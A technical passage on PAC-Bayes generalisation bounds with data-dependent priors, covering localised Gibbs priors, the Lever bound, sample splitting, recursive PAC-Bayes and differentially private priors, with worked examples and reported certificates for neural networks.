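The condition is sufficient, but ln ξ can overstate the harm. For example, a prior might memorise random labels on one sample in a million and otherwise not depend on the data. At β = 1,000, the rare samples alone contribute 10⁻⁶ × exp(500) to ξ, so ln ξ is about 486 and the bound rises by 0.49. Counting those samples as failures instead would add only 10⁻⁶ to δ. Proofs for data-dependent priors often set aside unlikely samples for this reason.

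The quantity ξ averages over samples from the unknown distribution D, so we cannot compute it from the one sample at hand. The only limit that holds for every prior rule is ln ξ ≤ β, which follows because L − L̂ never exceeds 1, and it makes the bound vacuous. To get a tighter limit, we have to restrict the prior rule.

### Three ways to control the moment

A distribution-dependent prior may depend on the data distribution D but not on the sample. Since D is the same for every sample, the averages over samples and hypotheses can be swapped, and ln ξ is at most β²/(8n), as for any fixed prior. A prior learned on separate data is also fixed with respect to the examples used in the bound, but setting that data aside leaves fewer of them. If a prior uses the whole sample, it must not depend much on any single example.

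Maurer quantifies this last restriction. Write the prior's density as proportional to exp(H(h, S)), and suppose that replacing one training example never changes H by more than c. Then

ln ξ ≤ (n/8) (β/n + 2c)².

With c = 0 this is the usual β²/(8n). A Gibbs distribution with inverse temperature γ has H = −γL̂, so c = γ/n, and using it as the prior gives ln ξ ≤ (β + 2γ)²/(8n). At n = 60,000 and β = 38,000, a prior with γ = 1,000 raises this limit from 3,008 to 3,333 nats. The extra 325 nats add 0.9 percentage points to the bound, so the prior is worth using if it reduces the KL divergence by more than 325 nats. Differential privacy also limits the influence of each example and leads to similar bounds.

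A Gaussian prior centred on trained weights A(S) needs a different proof, because its log density can change by any amount at points far from the centre. Let σ² be the prior's variance in each direction, and let V be the expected squared distance of A(S) from its average over samples. Maurer assumes that changing one example moves the weights by at most σ/√(12n). Then, for n > 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) under every Q is at most

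( 2KL(Q‖P_S) + 6V/σ² + ln(2√n) + 2 ln(1/δ) ) / n.

The ratio V/σ² is the average KL divergence between the priors that two independent samples would produce. Letting the prior depend on the data therefore adds little to the bound if training on fresh data would lead to nearly the same weights. For a deep network, neither V nor the effect of one example is easy to bound, and reordering hidden units can move the weights far without changing any prediction.

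Priors built from the data distribution leave the moment unchanged, but we cannot compute the KL divergence from such a prior directly because the prior is unknown.

### Catoni's localised prior

A good prior would favour predictors with low true risk. Catoni defines one by taking an ordinary prior P, fixed in advance, and reweighting it by the true risk at some inverse temperature α:

Π_α(h) = P(h) exp(−αL(h)) / E_P[exp(−αL)].

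This is the localised prior. It has the same form as the Gibbs posterior G_α at inverse temperature α, but with L in place of L̂. It does not depend on the sample, so the linear bound applies unchanged. However, the bound contains KL(Q‖Π_α), which depends on the unknown L.

Comparing the two densities shows how to remove the unknown part. Taking logarithms and averaging under Q gives

KL(Q‖Π_α) = KL(Q‖G_α) + α( L(Q) − L̂(Q) ) − ln E_{Π_α}[ exp(α(L − L̂)) ].

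We can compute KL(Q‖G_α) in principle, since G_α contains only the training loss. The next term is α times the generalisation gap of Q, the quantity we want to bound, so we can move it to the other side of the inequality. By Jensen's inequality, the last term is at most α(L̂(Π_α) − L(Π_α)), which is α times the difference between training loss and true risk for a randomised predictor fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality limits that difference to √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

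Inserting all this into the linear bound, for some β > α fixed in advance, gives with probability at least 1 − 2δ and for every Q

L(Q) − L̂(Q) ≤ [ KL(Q‖G_α) + β²/(8n) + ln(1/δ) + α√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) ] / (β − α).

The true risk no longer appears on the right-hand side. We started with a prior that nobody can compute, but the effective prior in the resulting bound is a Gibbs posterior of the training sample. Maurer notes that Catoni had already used the data-dependent Gibbs distribution as a prior in this way in 2003.

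In the two-level example with n = 10,000, the KL divergence from the original prior was 13.8 nats. At α = 40, the Gibbs posterior has 99.8% of its mass on the predictors with zero training loss, so the divergence from it is 0.002 nats. With β = 620 and a total failure probability of 0.05, the localised bound is 1.6%, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary linear bound. The binary-kl bound with the original prior is tighter than both, at 0.22%.

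On the temperature curve of the previous section, localisation removes everything to the left of α. For the Gibbs posterior at β,

KL(G_β‖G_α) = ∫_α^β ( L̂(G_γ) − L̂(G_β) ) dγ.

In the two-level example, the training loss drops at about 28, so starting at 40 leaves almost no area. With random labels, choosing α just after the point where the network starts to memorise makes the bound large even if the KL divergence is zero, because the term β²/(8n(β − α)) is never smaller than α/(2n), its value at β = 2α. As the previous section showed, the drop for two equally likely random labels should come no earlier than about 1.39n, so this term alone is at least 0.69.

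Localisation helps most when a model has many well-determined parameters. For one direction of a quadratic basin with βσ²c = 10,000, the divergence is 4.1 nats from the original Gaussian prior but only 0.10 nats from the Gibbs posterior at α = β/2. That choice of α also halves the denominator, which doubles each nat's contribution to the bound. Catoni still advises practitioners to try the simplest bounds first, because the more elaborate ones have looser constants and may be worse on small samples.

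### The Lever bound

In 2013, Guy Lever, François Laviolette and John Shawe-Taylor extended the idea by comparing the Gibbs posterior with its true-risk counterpart at the same inverse temperature. They bounded the KL divergence between the two by an expression that contains neither distribution. Oneto, Ridella and Anguita retrace the argument in *Tuning the Distribution Dependent Prior in the PAC-Bayes Framework*. Below, G stands for G_β, Π for Π_β, K for KL(G‖Π), and ℓ for ln(2√n/δ).

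1. **Compare the densities.** Setting Q = G and α = β in the comparison above makes KL(Q‖G_α) zero. This leaves K ≤ β( L(G) − L̂(G) ) + β( L̂(Π) − L(Π) ).
2. **Bound both differences.** Π is a valid prior, so the square-root bound applies to G and to Π itself on the same samples. The difference for G is at most √((K + ℓ)/(2n)). The difference for Π is at most √(ℓ/(2n)), because its divergence from itself is zero.
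3. **Solve for K.** Together these give K ≤ β( √(K + ℓ) + √ℓ ) / √(2n). Since K = ( √(K + ℓ) − √ℓ )( √(K + ℓ) + √ℓ ), we can divide by the common factor and get √(K + ℓ) ≤ √ℓ + β/√(2n).
4. **Square both sides.** This gives K ≤ β²/(2n) + β√(2ℓ/n).

The binary-kl bound with prior Π then becomes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

kl( L̂(G) ‖ L(G) ) ≤ ( √ℓ + β/√(2n) )² / n.

Published versions of the formula differ slightly. Oneto and colleagues state it with β²/n instead of β²/(2n). Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, use β²/(2n) but put the logarithm outside the square root. The four steps above give a smaller value than either version.

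For example, let n = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and β = 3,000. Then ℓ = 9.19 and the KL divergence is at most 75 + 52.5 = 127.5 nats, so the right side of the bound is 0.00228. If the Gibbs posterior has a training error of 5%, its true error is at most 6.6%. We did not need to estimate a partition function or know the size of the network.

By Pinsker's inequality, the generalisation gap is at most β/(2n) + √(ℓ/(2n)). Maurer obtained a similar bound directly from the general theorem, using the Gibbs posterior as its own prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, a single predictor drawn from G has a gap of at most β/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The leading term is twice that of the first bound, but Maurer's bound covers single draws and has no logarithm of n.

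Oneto and colleagues also found a sharper version for the case where the Gibbs posterior and the bound use the same loss. They keep the gap of G from step 1 instead of replacing it with its upper limit. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

kl( L̂(G) ‖ L(G) ) ≤ [ β|L(G) − L̂(G)| + β√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

The true risk now appears on both sides, so a computer has to find the largest value that satisfies the inequality. This version gave the lowest bounds on an artificial problem with linear classifiers and up to 200 points on two circles. The advantage is large when the training loss is small. The table shows the bounds on the true risk for zero training loss, n = 60,000 and a total failure probability of 0.05.

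| β | β/n | Lever bound | Version that keeps the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.23% | 0.05% |
| 30,000 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| 60,000 | 1 | 40.4% | 10.3% |
| 120,000 | 2 | 86.9% | 80.1% |
| 180,000 | 3 | 98.9% | 94.2% |

Both versions require either fixing β in advance or taking a union bound over a list of values. Both also become useless once β is a few times n, and a better proof could not prevent this, because the bounds depend on the data only through the training loss. If the Gibbs posterior at some β can memorise labels drawn uniformly at random from ten classes, its training loss is zero and its true risk is 0.9. A bound that holds for every distribution must then be at least 0.9 at that β, even when the labels are real and the network generalises well.

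### The test with true and random labels

To test how much this matters in practice, Dziugaite and Roy trained a fully connected network on MNIST with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, keeping β fixed throughout each run of 1,000 passes over the data. They did this for a wide range of β, with both true and random labels, and compared the estimated gap with the Lever bound.

With random labels, the network learned nothing when β was below about 1,000, and its training error stayed near 90%. Once β exceeded the number of training examples, the network began to overfit heavily and the generalisation gap rose steeply, as the Lever bound predicted.

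With true labels the training error fell towards zero as β increased. The gap grew somewhat for β between 10⁴ and 10⁶ and then shrank again. The Lever bound rose with β exactly as before, so it became vacuous long before the network reached its lowest error. In a separate set of runs with true labels, Dziugaite and Roy reported these values:

| β | Test error | Lever bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12% | 26% |
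| 30,000 | 7% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 100% |

The bound is informative only for the least accurate of these three networks. It also rises sooner here than in the earlier table, probably because the sampler used cross-entropy (log loss) instead of the error rate. For a loss with range B, the argument gives the same limit on the KL divergence with βB in place of β.

They found the same pattern on a synthetic data set with only 50 training examples. The sampler approximates the Gibbs posterior, so these experiments do not test the theorem exactly, but no measured error exceeded the theorem's bound.

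Dziugaite and Roy conclude that the Lever bound is too loose because it replaces the KL divergence with an upper bound that is the same for all data. That upper bound has to allow for random labels, even when a network can learn the actual data easily. Maurer draws the same conclusion for β > n. In that range, the Gibbs posterior fails to generalise on very difficult data or random labels but can still generalise on easier data, so a useful bound must depend on the data or their distribution.

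The temperature-curve estimates of Maurer and colleagues are one example. Another option is to keep the KL divergence in the bound and compute it for a prior learned from actual examples.

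## Priors learned on a separate part of the sample

The simplest way to learn a prior from examples is to divide the sample before training starts. Let S₁ be the first m points, S₂ the other n − m points, and L̂₂ the training loss on S₂ alone. Any procedure may turn S₁ into a prior P₁. One might train a network on S₁, for example, and centre a Gaussian on its weights. With probability at least 1 − δ over the whole sample, every posterior Q then satisfies

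kl( L̂₂(Q) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P₁) + ln(2√(n−m)/δ) ) / (n − m),

provided that S₂ has at least eight points. The proof conditions on S₁:

1. Fix S₁ at any value. P₁ is then a fixed distribution, and the points of S₂ are still independent draws from D, because they are independent of S₁.
2. Apply the binary-kl bound to S₂ alone. For this S₁, the chance that any Q violates it is at most δ.
3. This holds for every value of S₁, so the overall chance of a violation is also at most δ.

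The posterior may use all n points, because the bound holds for every Q simultaneously. Memorising points in S₁ does not lower the bound, since they don't count towards L̂₂. Memorising points in S₂ lowers L̂₂ but increases the divergence, because P₁ was learned without them. The width of the prior, and β in the linear bound, can also be tuned on S₁ without a union bound. The division into S₁ and S₂ must not depend on the examples. Trying several divisions and reporting the best one requires a union bound.

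Splitting the sample makes the bound's denominator smaller. In the earlier MNIST-sized example, with 60,000 images, a training loss of 2% and a divergence of 3,000 nats, the bound was 9.9%. If half the images are used to learn the prior, the divergence must fall to about 1,500 nats to keep the same bound. If it falls to 300 nats, the bound is 4.7%.

### First tests on support vector machines

Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor proposed splitting the sample in 2007. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors* (2012), Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues developed the method for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers in a space of transformed inputs. They trained a machine on half of the training data and centred a Gaussian prior along its weight vector. The posterior was a Gaussian centred along the weight vector of a machine trained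 on all the data. They tried ten distances of the prior from the origin, which adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the bound's complexity term.

They also tested a prior that needs no split. Its centre is the average of label times transformed input under the true distribution. This average is unknown, but the whole sample gives an estimate, and the bound includes an allowance for the estimation error. The table shows the average bounds on the error of the randomised classifier, with δ = 0.01:

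| Data set | Training examples | Prior centred at zero | Prior from half the data | Prior from the estimated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4,496 | 14.8% | 8.8% | 10.7% |
| Waveform | 4,000 | 19.0% | 15.1% | 13.3% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 614 | 39.0% | 41.1% | 35.2% |
| Ringnorm | 5,920 | 19.8% | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Spam | 3,680 | 23.0% | 17.1% | 22.1% |

Splitting the sample tightened the bound on four data sets and loosened it on the smallest, where only 307 examples remained to compute it. Parrado-Hernández and colleagues also trained a support vector machine that keeps its weight vector close to the prior's centre, whereas an ordinary one keeps it short. This cut the bound further, to 3.7% on the digits and 4.6% on Ringnorm. On Pima the bound was 38.6%, barely better than with the prior centred at zero.

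### The oracle prior

Suppose a fixed training method maps each sample S to a posterior Q_S. In 2003, John Langford and Avrim Blum considered which prior makes the bound smallest on average over samples. If the bound is linear in the KL divergence, the best prior minimises E_S[KL(Q_S‖P)], which makes it the average posterior, Q̄ = E_S[Q_S]. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, call it the oracle prior, because computing it requires knowing the data distribution.

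Its optimality follows from Catoni's identity in the section on the theorem,

E_S[KL(Q_S‖P)] = E_S[KL(Q_S‖Q̄)] + KL(Q̄‖P).

The identity follows from writing ln(Q_S(h)/P(h)) as ln(Q_S(h)/Q̄(h)) + ln(Q̄(h)/P(h)) and averaging over predictors h drawn from Q_S, then over samples. The first logarithm averages to I(h; S), the mutual information between predictor and sample. The second averages to KL(Q̄‖P), because a predictor drawn this way has distribution Q̄ overall. When P = Q̄, the second term is zero and only the mutual information remains.

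The same argument works after a split. For a fixed S₁, the best prior is the average of Q_S over draws of the remaining data S₂. The expected divergence is then the conditional mutual information I(h; S₂|S₁), which is the information h gives about S₂ once S₁ is known. If the posteriors are Gaussians with variance σ² centred on the trained weights, and the prior must be a Gaussian of the same width, its best centre is the average of the trained weights given S₁. The expected divergence is then the total variance of the trained weights around that centre, divided by 2σ².

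### When a split beats the oracle

No prior fixed without data can do better on average than the oracle prior. Dziugaite and colleagues proved that a prior learned from data sometimes can, even though it leaves fewer points for the bound. They use a variant of the linear bound in which c stands for β divided by the number of examples and lies between 0 and 2:

L(Q) ≤ [ L̂(Q) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) )/(cn) ] / (1 − c/2).

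After a split, L̂₂ replaces L̂ and n − m replaces n. Taking averages over samples, with the best prior in each case, and comparing the two versions shows that the split gives the smaller bound exactly when

I(h; S)/n − I(h; S₂|S₁)/(n−m) > c E[ L̂₂(Q) − L̂(Q) ] + ln(1/δ) m/(n(n−m)).

The left side is the reduction in information per example. This reduction has to exceed the combined effect of two changes. The posterior may have a higher loss on S₂ than on the whole sample, and the confidence term is larger because it is divided by fewer examples.

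If training treats all examples alike, the left side cannot be positive. Let a_k be the information that h gives about one more example when k others are known. Because the examples are independent, a_k is also the information that h and those k examples together give about the next one, so a_k cannot decrease as k grows. I(h; S) is the sum of all n terms, and I(h; S₂|S₁) is the sum of the last n − m, whose average is at least as large as the average of all n. The split can therefore beat the oracle only if some examples influence the result more than others and the split puts the influential ones into S₁.

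Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with shrinking steps has this property, and Dziugaite and colleagues use it in their example. The training set has 100 points with two equally likely labels. Each input contains a clear signal of its label, followed by 1,000 coordinates of noise. The algorithm trains a linear classifier in one pass over the data, adding each input times its label to the weights, with a step size proportional to 1/t at step t. It then adds Gaussian noise to the weights on the noise coordinates. The classifier's expected training error is at most 2.7%, but its weights keep a strong trace of the noise in the first few inputs.

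With the oracle prior, the mutual information is 49.8 nats. Adding ln(1/δ) = 3.0 and dividing by 100 gives 0.528. The linear bound is at least twice this number for any c, or about 1.06, so it is vacuous. If the first 24 points go to the prior, the remaining information is only 1.0 nat, and the bound falls to about 0.15, although it now rests on 76 points. (The paper gives the step size as 1/t, but its constants reproduce the published bounds only with 2/t.)

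The linear bound exaggerates the difference between the two priors. With the same divergences, the binary-kl bound would be about 43% for the oracle prior, even with no training errors, and about 15% for the prior learned from 24 points. Splitting the sample still gives a much tighter bound, but the oracle bound is no longer vacuous.

### Certificates for neural networks

Nobody can compute the average posterior for a real network, so Dziugaite and colleagues approximated it by running SGD twice from the same random starting weights. They centred the prior on the weights from a run that used only the first m points, and the posterior on the weights from a run that used the whole sample. Both runs processed the first m points in the same order during the first pass, so their early steps were identical.

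On MNIST, the best bound was about 11%. The best published bound for weights found by ordinary SGD had been 46%, which Wenda Zhou and colleagues obtained in 2019 by compressing the network. For all three combinations of network and dataset, the bound was tightest when some of the data was used to learn the prior. Training longer, to a lower training error, loosened the bounds. This suggests that the late steps of SGD move the weights in ways the shorter run does not predict.

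To see how much better an ideal prior would be, they replaced S₂ with fresh examples and trained on these together with S₁. The resulting weights are an unbiased estimate of the best centre for the prior. When m was small, the fresh examples brought the prior closer to the final weights, but they made no difference once m reached about 40% of the sample.

In a second set of experiments, they trained the posterior by minimising the bound itself, starting near the prior's centre. For a fully connected MNIST network with 837,610 parameters, a prior that used no data gave a bound of 30.3% and a test error of 11.6%. A prior learned from 70% of the data gave a bound of 3.1% and a test error of 2.2%. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the best bound was about 23% and the test error about 20%. Ordinary training of the same network gave an error of about 16%.

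María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tightened these certificates in 2021 with larger convolutional networks. Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2022), in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, improved on them by changing the training objective. The error rate has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so most methods minimise a smooth substitute. In a network with Gaussian weights in the last layer, however, the outputs are Gaussian once the earlier layers' values are known. The probability of an error then has a useful gradient, which Clerico and colleagues estimate by sampling. All the bounds in the table hold with probability at least 0.965:

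| Data and network | Data used for the prior | Bound, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Bound, Clerico and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | none | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 50% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | 29.0% | 20.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 16.7% | 16.0% |

Learning the prior reduces the MNIST bound by a factor of more than nine and brings the bounds close to the measured errors. Without data in the prior, Clerico and colleagues' MNIST network had a test error of 2.7% and a bound of 13.5%. With a learned prior, their nine-layer CIFAR-10 network had a test error of 19.5%, about one percentage point below its bound.

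Later bounds without learned priors are still looser than those with them. García-Pérez and colleagues proved an error bound of 33.5% for an MNIST network whose test error was 16.3%, or 9.6% without the noise in its weights. They describe their CIFAR-10 bounds, the best of which is 73.8%, as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks, which can be true only among bounds whose priors use no data. They also note that the deeper CIFAR-10 networks of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues have vacuous bounds without learned priors.

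Learned priors also help outside classification. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) studied policies learned from records of past decisions and their rewards. Some of the bounds guaranteed rewards surprisingly close to the actual ones, particularly with data-dependent priors.

The certificates above apply to networks that redraw their weights for every prediction. Conditioning on S₁ also works for the single-draw bound, which covers one predictor drawn from Q and used for every prediction. *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds of this kind to certify a single weighted vote among many predictors, including predictors built from the data.

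### Reusing the data

Splitting leaves S₁ out of the training loss in the bound. Cross-fitting, a technique from statistics, brings it back by letting the two parts swap roles. Take two halves of n/2 points each, and learn a prior P₁ from S₁ and a prior P₂ from S₂. Then apply the split bound twice, with failure probability δ/2 each time. One application combines P₁ with the loss on S₂, and the other combines P₂ with the loss on S₁. Both hold for the same Q, and since kl is convex, we can average them:

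kl( L̂(Q) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P₁) + KL(Q‖P₂) + 2 ln(4√(n/2)/δ) ) / n.

The training loss now covers the whole sample and the denominator is n again, but the numerator contains two divergences. If they are equal, the penalty is no smaller than for a single split. The posterior also has to be close to both priors, and networks trained on different halves can have very different weights. Training a separate posterior near each prior and choosing between the two at random for each prediction avoids this problem. The true risk of this mixture is at most the average of the two bounds. Cross-fitting therefore makes the result less dependent on an arbitrary split but does not make the guarantee much stronger.

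Recursive PAC-Bayes addresses a different loss. In the split bound, a prior learned from 30,000 points counts for no more than the same prior learned from 30, because the bound ignores the evidence that the prior already predicts well. Seldin describes this as a leak that loses confidence information whenever a new posterior replaces the old prior. To stop the leak, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, write the true risk as

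L(Q) = [ L(Q) − γL(P₁) ] + γL(P₁),

with a number γ, usually between 0 and 1, that does not depend on S₂. The two parts call for different bounds:

- **The prior's own risk, L(P₁).** P₁ is a posterior relative to an older prior P₀ that uses no data. A posterior may depend on any part of the sample, so the ordinary bound with P₀ limits L(P₁) using all n points.
- **The excess loss in brackets.** Here P₁ acts as the prior, so only S₂ can provide the estimate. If Q and P₁ tend to make the same mistakes, the excess loss varies less than the loss of Q, and fewer points are enough to estimate it.

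On a single example, the excess loss is −γ, 0, 1 − γ or 1. The binary-kl bound cannot take advantage of small variance in a quantity with several values, so Wu and colleagues replace the excess loss with three binary variables that indicate whether it reaches 0, 1 − γ and 1. They bound each variable separately and add the results, weighted by the distances between the levels.

The risk of P₁ can be split in the same way, which gives a chain of predictors. Each one is trained on the data up to its own stage and tested on its own part and all later parts. Wu and colleagues used γ = 1/2 and up to eight parts, which grew from 469 to 30,000 examples. On MNIST, their final bound of about 16% was the sum of a 7.4% bound on the excess loss in the last stage and 8.3% from half of the previous stage's bound of 16.6%.

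The table compares their results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The third method subtracts the loss of one fixed predictor trained on S₁, an idea that Zakaria Mhammedi and colleagues proposed in 2019.

| Method | MNIST: test error / bound | Fashion-MNIST: test error / bound |
|---|---|---|
| Prior without data | 33.5% / 45.7% | 38.4% / 46.4% |
| Prior from half the data | 37.1% / 40.8% | 41.3% / 44.0% |
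| Same, with excess loss | 15.1% / 19.2% | 28.5% / 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 parts | 13.9% / 32.1% | 26.6% / 40.4% |
| Recursive, 8 parts | 9.7% / 15.8% | 19.2% / 24.2% |

Eight stages gave the lowest errors and the lowest bounds. With only two parts, the recursive bound was looser than the one with a fixed reference predictor. The comparison is fair within this set-up, but all the networks are weak. Clerico and colleagues certified an MNIST error of 1.4% using a convolutional network and a plain split of the sample into halves. The recursive experiments do not show how much the method would add when the prior is already that accurate.

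### Is the bound only a held-out test?

If the prior is already a well-trained network and the posterior hardly differs from it, then S₂ is mainly a test set. García-Pérez and colleagues avoid learned priors for this reason. They argue that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, the approach amounts to an ordinary train-test split with PAC-Bayes as an added complication. They point out that the posteriors of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had negligible divergence from their priors and performed no better than those priors.

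Clerico and colleagues' results allow a direct check. For the nine-layer CIFAR-10 network, the published penalty corresponds to a divergence of only 1.8 nats. Training on the second half of the data lowered the error on that half from 19.3% to 19.1%. Suppose that we skip this step and use the second half as a test set for P₁. For a randomised predictor fixed in advance, a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality gives

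kl( L̂₂(P₁) ‖ L(P₁) ) ≤ ln(1/δ)/(n − m).

With the same failure probabilities and the same allowance for sampling error, the simple test certifies an error of at most 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for the PAC-Bayes posterior. The posterior's bound is higher because the improvement from further training is too small to offset the larger penalty.

Part of that penalty remains even at zero divergence, since the binary-kl bound contains ln(2√(n−m)/δ) instead of ln(1/δ). The difference matters most in small samples. If a predictor makes no mistakes on 50 held-out points and δ = 0.05, the test bound is 5.8% and the PAC-Bayes bound with zero divergence is 10.7%. But holding out 50 points from a small sample can noticeably weaken the predictor, whereas a PAC-Bayes posterior can be trained on them. Whether PAC-Bayes gives the better guarantee depends on how much Q gains from S₂ for each nat of divergence.

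Dziugaite and colleagues concede that training on most of the data and testing on the small remainder gives the tightest guarantee, but they defend learned priors for two other reasons. First, the posterior depends on the entire sample, so the bound applies to a predictor that a held-out test of an earlier network does not cover. Second, a held-out test shows only that a predictor generalises, while the divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound can help explain why. The divergence measures how predictable the result of training is from part of the data, which is a form of stability.

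This defence fits their 11% bound for MNIST well. The posterior is centred on the weights ordinary SGD found using all 60,000 images, and the divergence measures how far those weights are from the ones found by training on only part of the data. The defence is much less convincing for the nine-layer CIFAR-10 network, where the divergence is 1.8 nats and nearly all the learning took place while training the prior. In that case, the bound can explain why the last small adjustment did no harm, but it doesn't explain the prior's accuracy, which is simply measured on S₂.

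## Priors learned on the whole sample by differentially private training

Splitting the sample leaves fewer examples for the bound. The alternative is to learn the prior from all n examples with a training method that adds enough noise to hide each example's influence. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 to protect people's records in databases, measures this influence. Dziugaite and Roy used it in 2018 to prove a PAC-Bayes theorem for priors learned this way.

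### Privacy and max-information

A randomised algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in a single example and for every set B of possible outputs,

Pr[ A(S) ∈ B ] ≤ exp(ε) Pr[ A(S′) ∈ B ].

At ε = 0.03, replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 3%. At ε = 1, it can multiply the probability by up to about 2.7. The guarantee extends to anything we compute from the output without looking at the data again. For example, if A returns a weight vector w₀, a Gaussian prior centred on w₀ is as private as w₀.

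Max-information measures how far the output depends on the sample as a whole. Let W = A(S), and let S̃ be a fresh sample that has nothing to do with W. For a small number b ≥ 0, the max-information I_b is the smallest k such that every event E satisfies

Pr[ (S, W) ∈ E ] ≤ exp(k) Pr[ (S̃, W) ∈ E ] + b.

So if an event has a small probability p when the output and sample are independent, its probability is at most exp(k)p + b when they are dependent.

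Suppose the sample is one fair coin flip, and A reports it correctly with probability 3/4. Changing the flip can triple the probability of a report, so ε = ln 3, or 1.10. The report matches the actual flip with probability 3/4 and an independent flip with probability 1/2, so the max-information with b = 0 is ln 1.5, or 0.41 nats.

In 2015 Dwork and colleagues proved two limits for ε-private algorithms and n independent examples:

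I₀ ≤ nε,

I_b ≤ nε²/2 + ε√( n ln(2/b) / 2 )  for b > 0.

The first limit follows from replacing the examples one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most exp(ε), and after n replacements the sample is independent of the output. The second limit is much smaller when ε is small, because the influences of different examples partly cancel.

### The bound for a private prior

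Let P_S be the prior that a private algorithm produces from S. Dziugaite and Roy prove their bound in four steps:

1. For any distribution P, let R(P) be the set of samples on which the binary-kl bound with prior P and failure probability δ′ is false for at least one Q. If P is fixed in advance, S falls into R(P) with probability at most δ′.
2. Suppose that we learn the prior from the unrelated sample S̃. It is then fixed as far as S is concerned, so S falls into R(P_S̃) with probability at most δ′.
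3. Now learn the prior from S itself. By the definition of max-information, S falls into R(P_S) with probability at most exp(I_b)δ′ + b.
4. Choose δ′ = (δ − b) exp(−I_b), which makes this probability at most δ. The binary-kl bound contains ln(1/δ′), so the max-information is simply added to the KL divergence.

Setting b = δ/2 and using the second limit, we get that with probability at least 1 − δ every Q satisfies

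kl( L̂(Q) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P_S) + ln(4√n/δ) ) / n + ε²/2 + ε√( ln(4/δ) / (2n) ).

The term ε²/2 does not shrink as n grows, so ε has to be small. The table shows the effect for n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05:

| | ε = 0.03 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the max-information | 38 nats | 30,363 nats |
| Bound with zero training loss and zero divergence | 0.08% | 39.7% |
| Bound with 2% training loss and a divergence of 300 nats | 3.9% | 45.4% |

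With a fixed prior, the bound in the last case would be 3.8%, so privacy at ε = 0.03 raises the bound by about 0.1 percentage points. At ε = 1, the bound is at least 39.7% even with a perfect fit and no divergence.

### One draw from a Gibbs posterior

The exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar proposed in 2007, is a standard way to make a choice private. It picks each option with a probability that falls exponentially with its loss. If the loss is the training loss, the result is a single draw from the Gibbs posterior, whose density is P(h) exp(−βL̂(h))/Z.

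Replacing one of the n examples changes L̂(h) by at most 1/n for every h. The exponential then changes by a factor of at most exp(β/n), and so does its average Z. The density changes by at most the product of the two factors, so the draw is private with

ε = 2β/n.

For a loss with range B, ε is 2βB/n. Keeping ε at 0.03 with 60,000 examples and a loss in [0,1] requires β = 900. The ordinary Bayesian posterior for a log loss capped at 4 has β = n, which gives ε = 8.

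Differential privacy holds for a single draw from the Gibbs posterior, but not for the whole distribution. The distribution is a fixed function of the sample, and anyone who knew its density exactly could work out differences in training loss between predictors. Rivasplata and colleagues nevertheless apply the second max-information limit to a prior that is the entire Gibbs posterior. Their proof would need a limit for the distribution itself, but the limit they use holds for a single draw.

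A simpler argument in the same paper does cover this prior. Replacing the Gibbs posterior of S with that of a fixed sample changes the density by a factor of at most exp(nε), so the logarithm of the exponential moment ξ grows by at most nε. For ε = 0.03 and n = 60,000, that is 1,800 nats. Maurer's limit for Gibbs priors, given earlier, adds only about 290 nats if the bound itself uses β = 38,000.

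### Approximate sampling and the Wasserstein repair

Dziugaite and Roy use Langevin sampling because nobody can sample exactly from the Gibbs posterior of a neural network, but this breaks the exact privacy guarantee. A Langevin step adds Gaussian noise to a point that depends on the data. The ratio of two Gaussian densities with different centres is unbounded in the tails, so even one step isn't ε-differentially private for any finite ε. The sampler's distribution approaches the Gibbs posterior over time, but ε-privacy requires a bound on the density ratio even for very unlikely outputs, and the known convergence results don't provide one.

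A bound is still possible if the sampler's output w is close to an exact private draw w*. Let N(w) and N(w*) be Gaussian priors with variance σ² centred on the two points, and let d = ‖w − w*‖/σ. The private-prior theorem holds for N(w*), which we cannot compute. But for every Q,

KL(Q‖N(w*)) ≤ KL(Q‖N(w)) + d²/2 + d E_{v∼Q}‖v − w‖/σ.

We can therefore use the prior N(w) and add the last two terms. To control d, Dziugaite and Roy use the 2-Wasserstein distance between the sampler's distribution and the Gibbs posterior. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance between w and w* over all ways of drawing the two jointly. If it equals D, Markov's inequality gives ‖w − w*‖² ≤ D²/δ₂ with probability at least 1 − δ₂, which adds δ₂ to the bound's failure probability. The output w need not be private.

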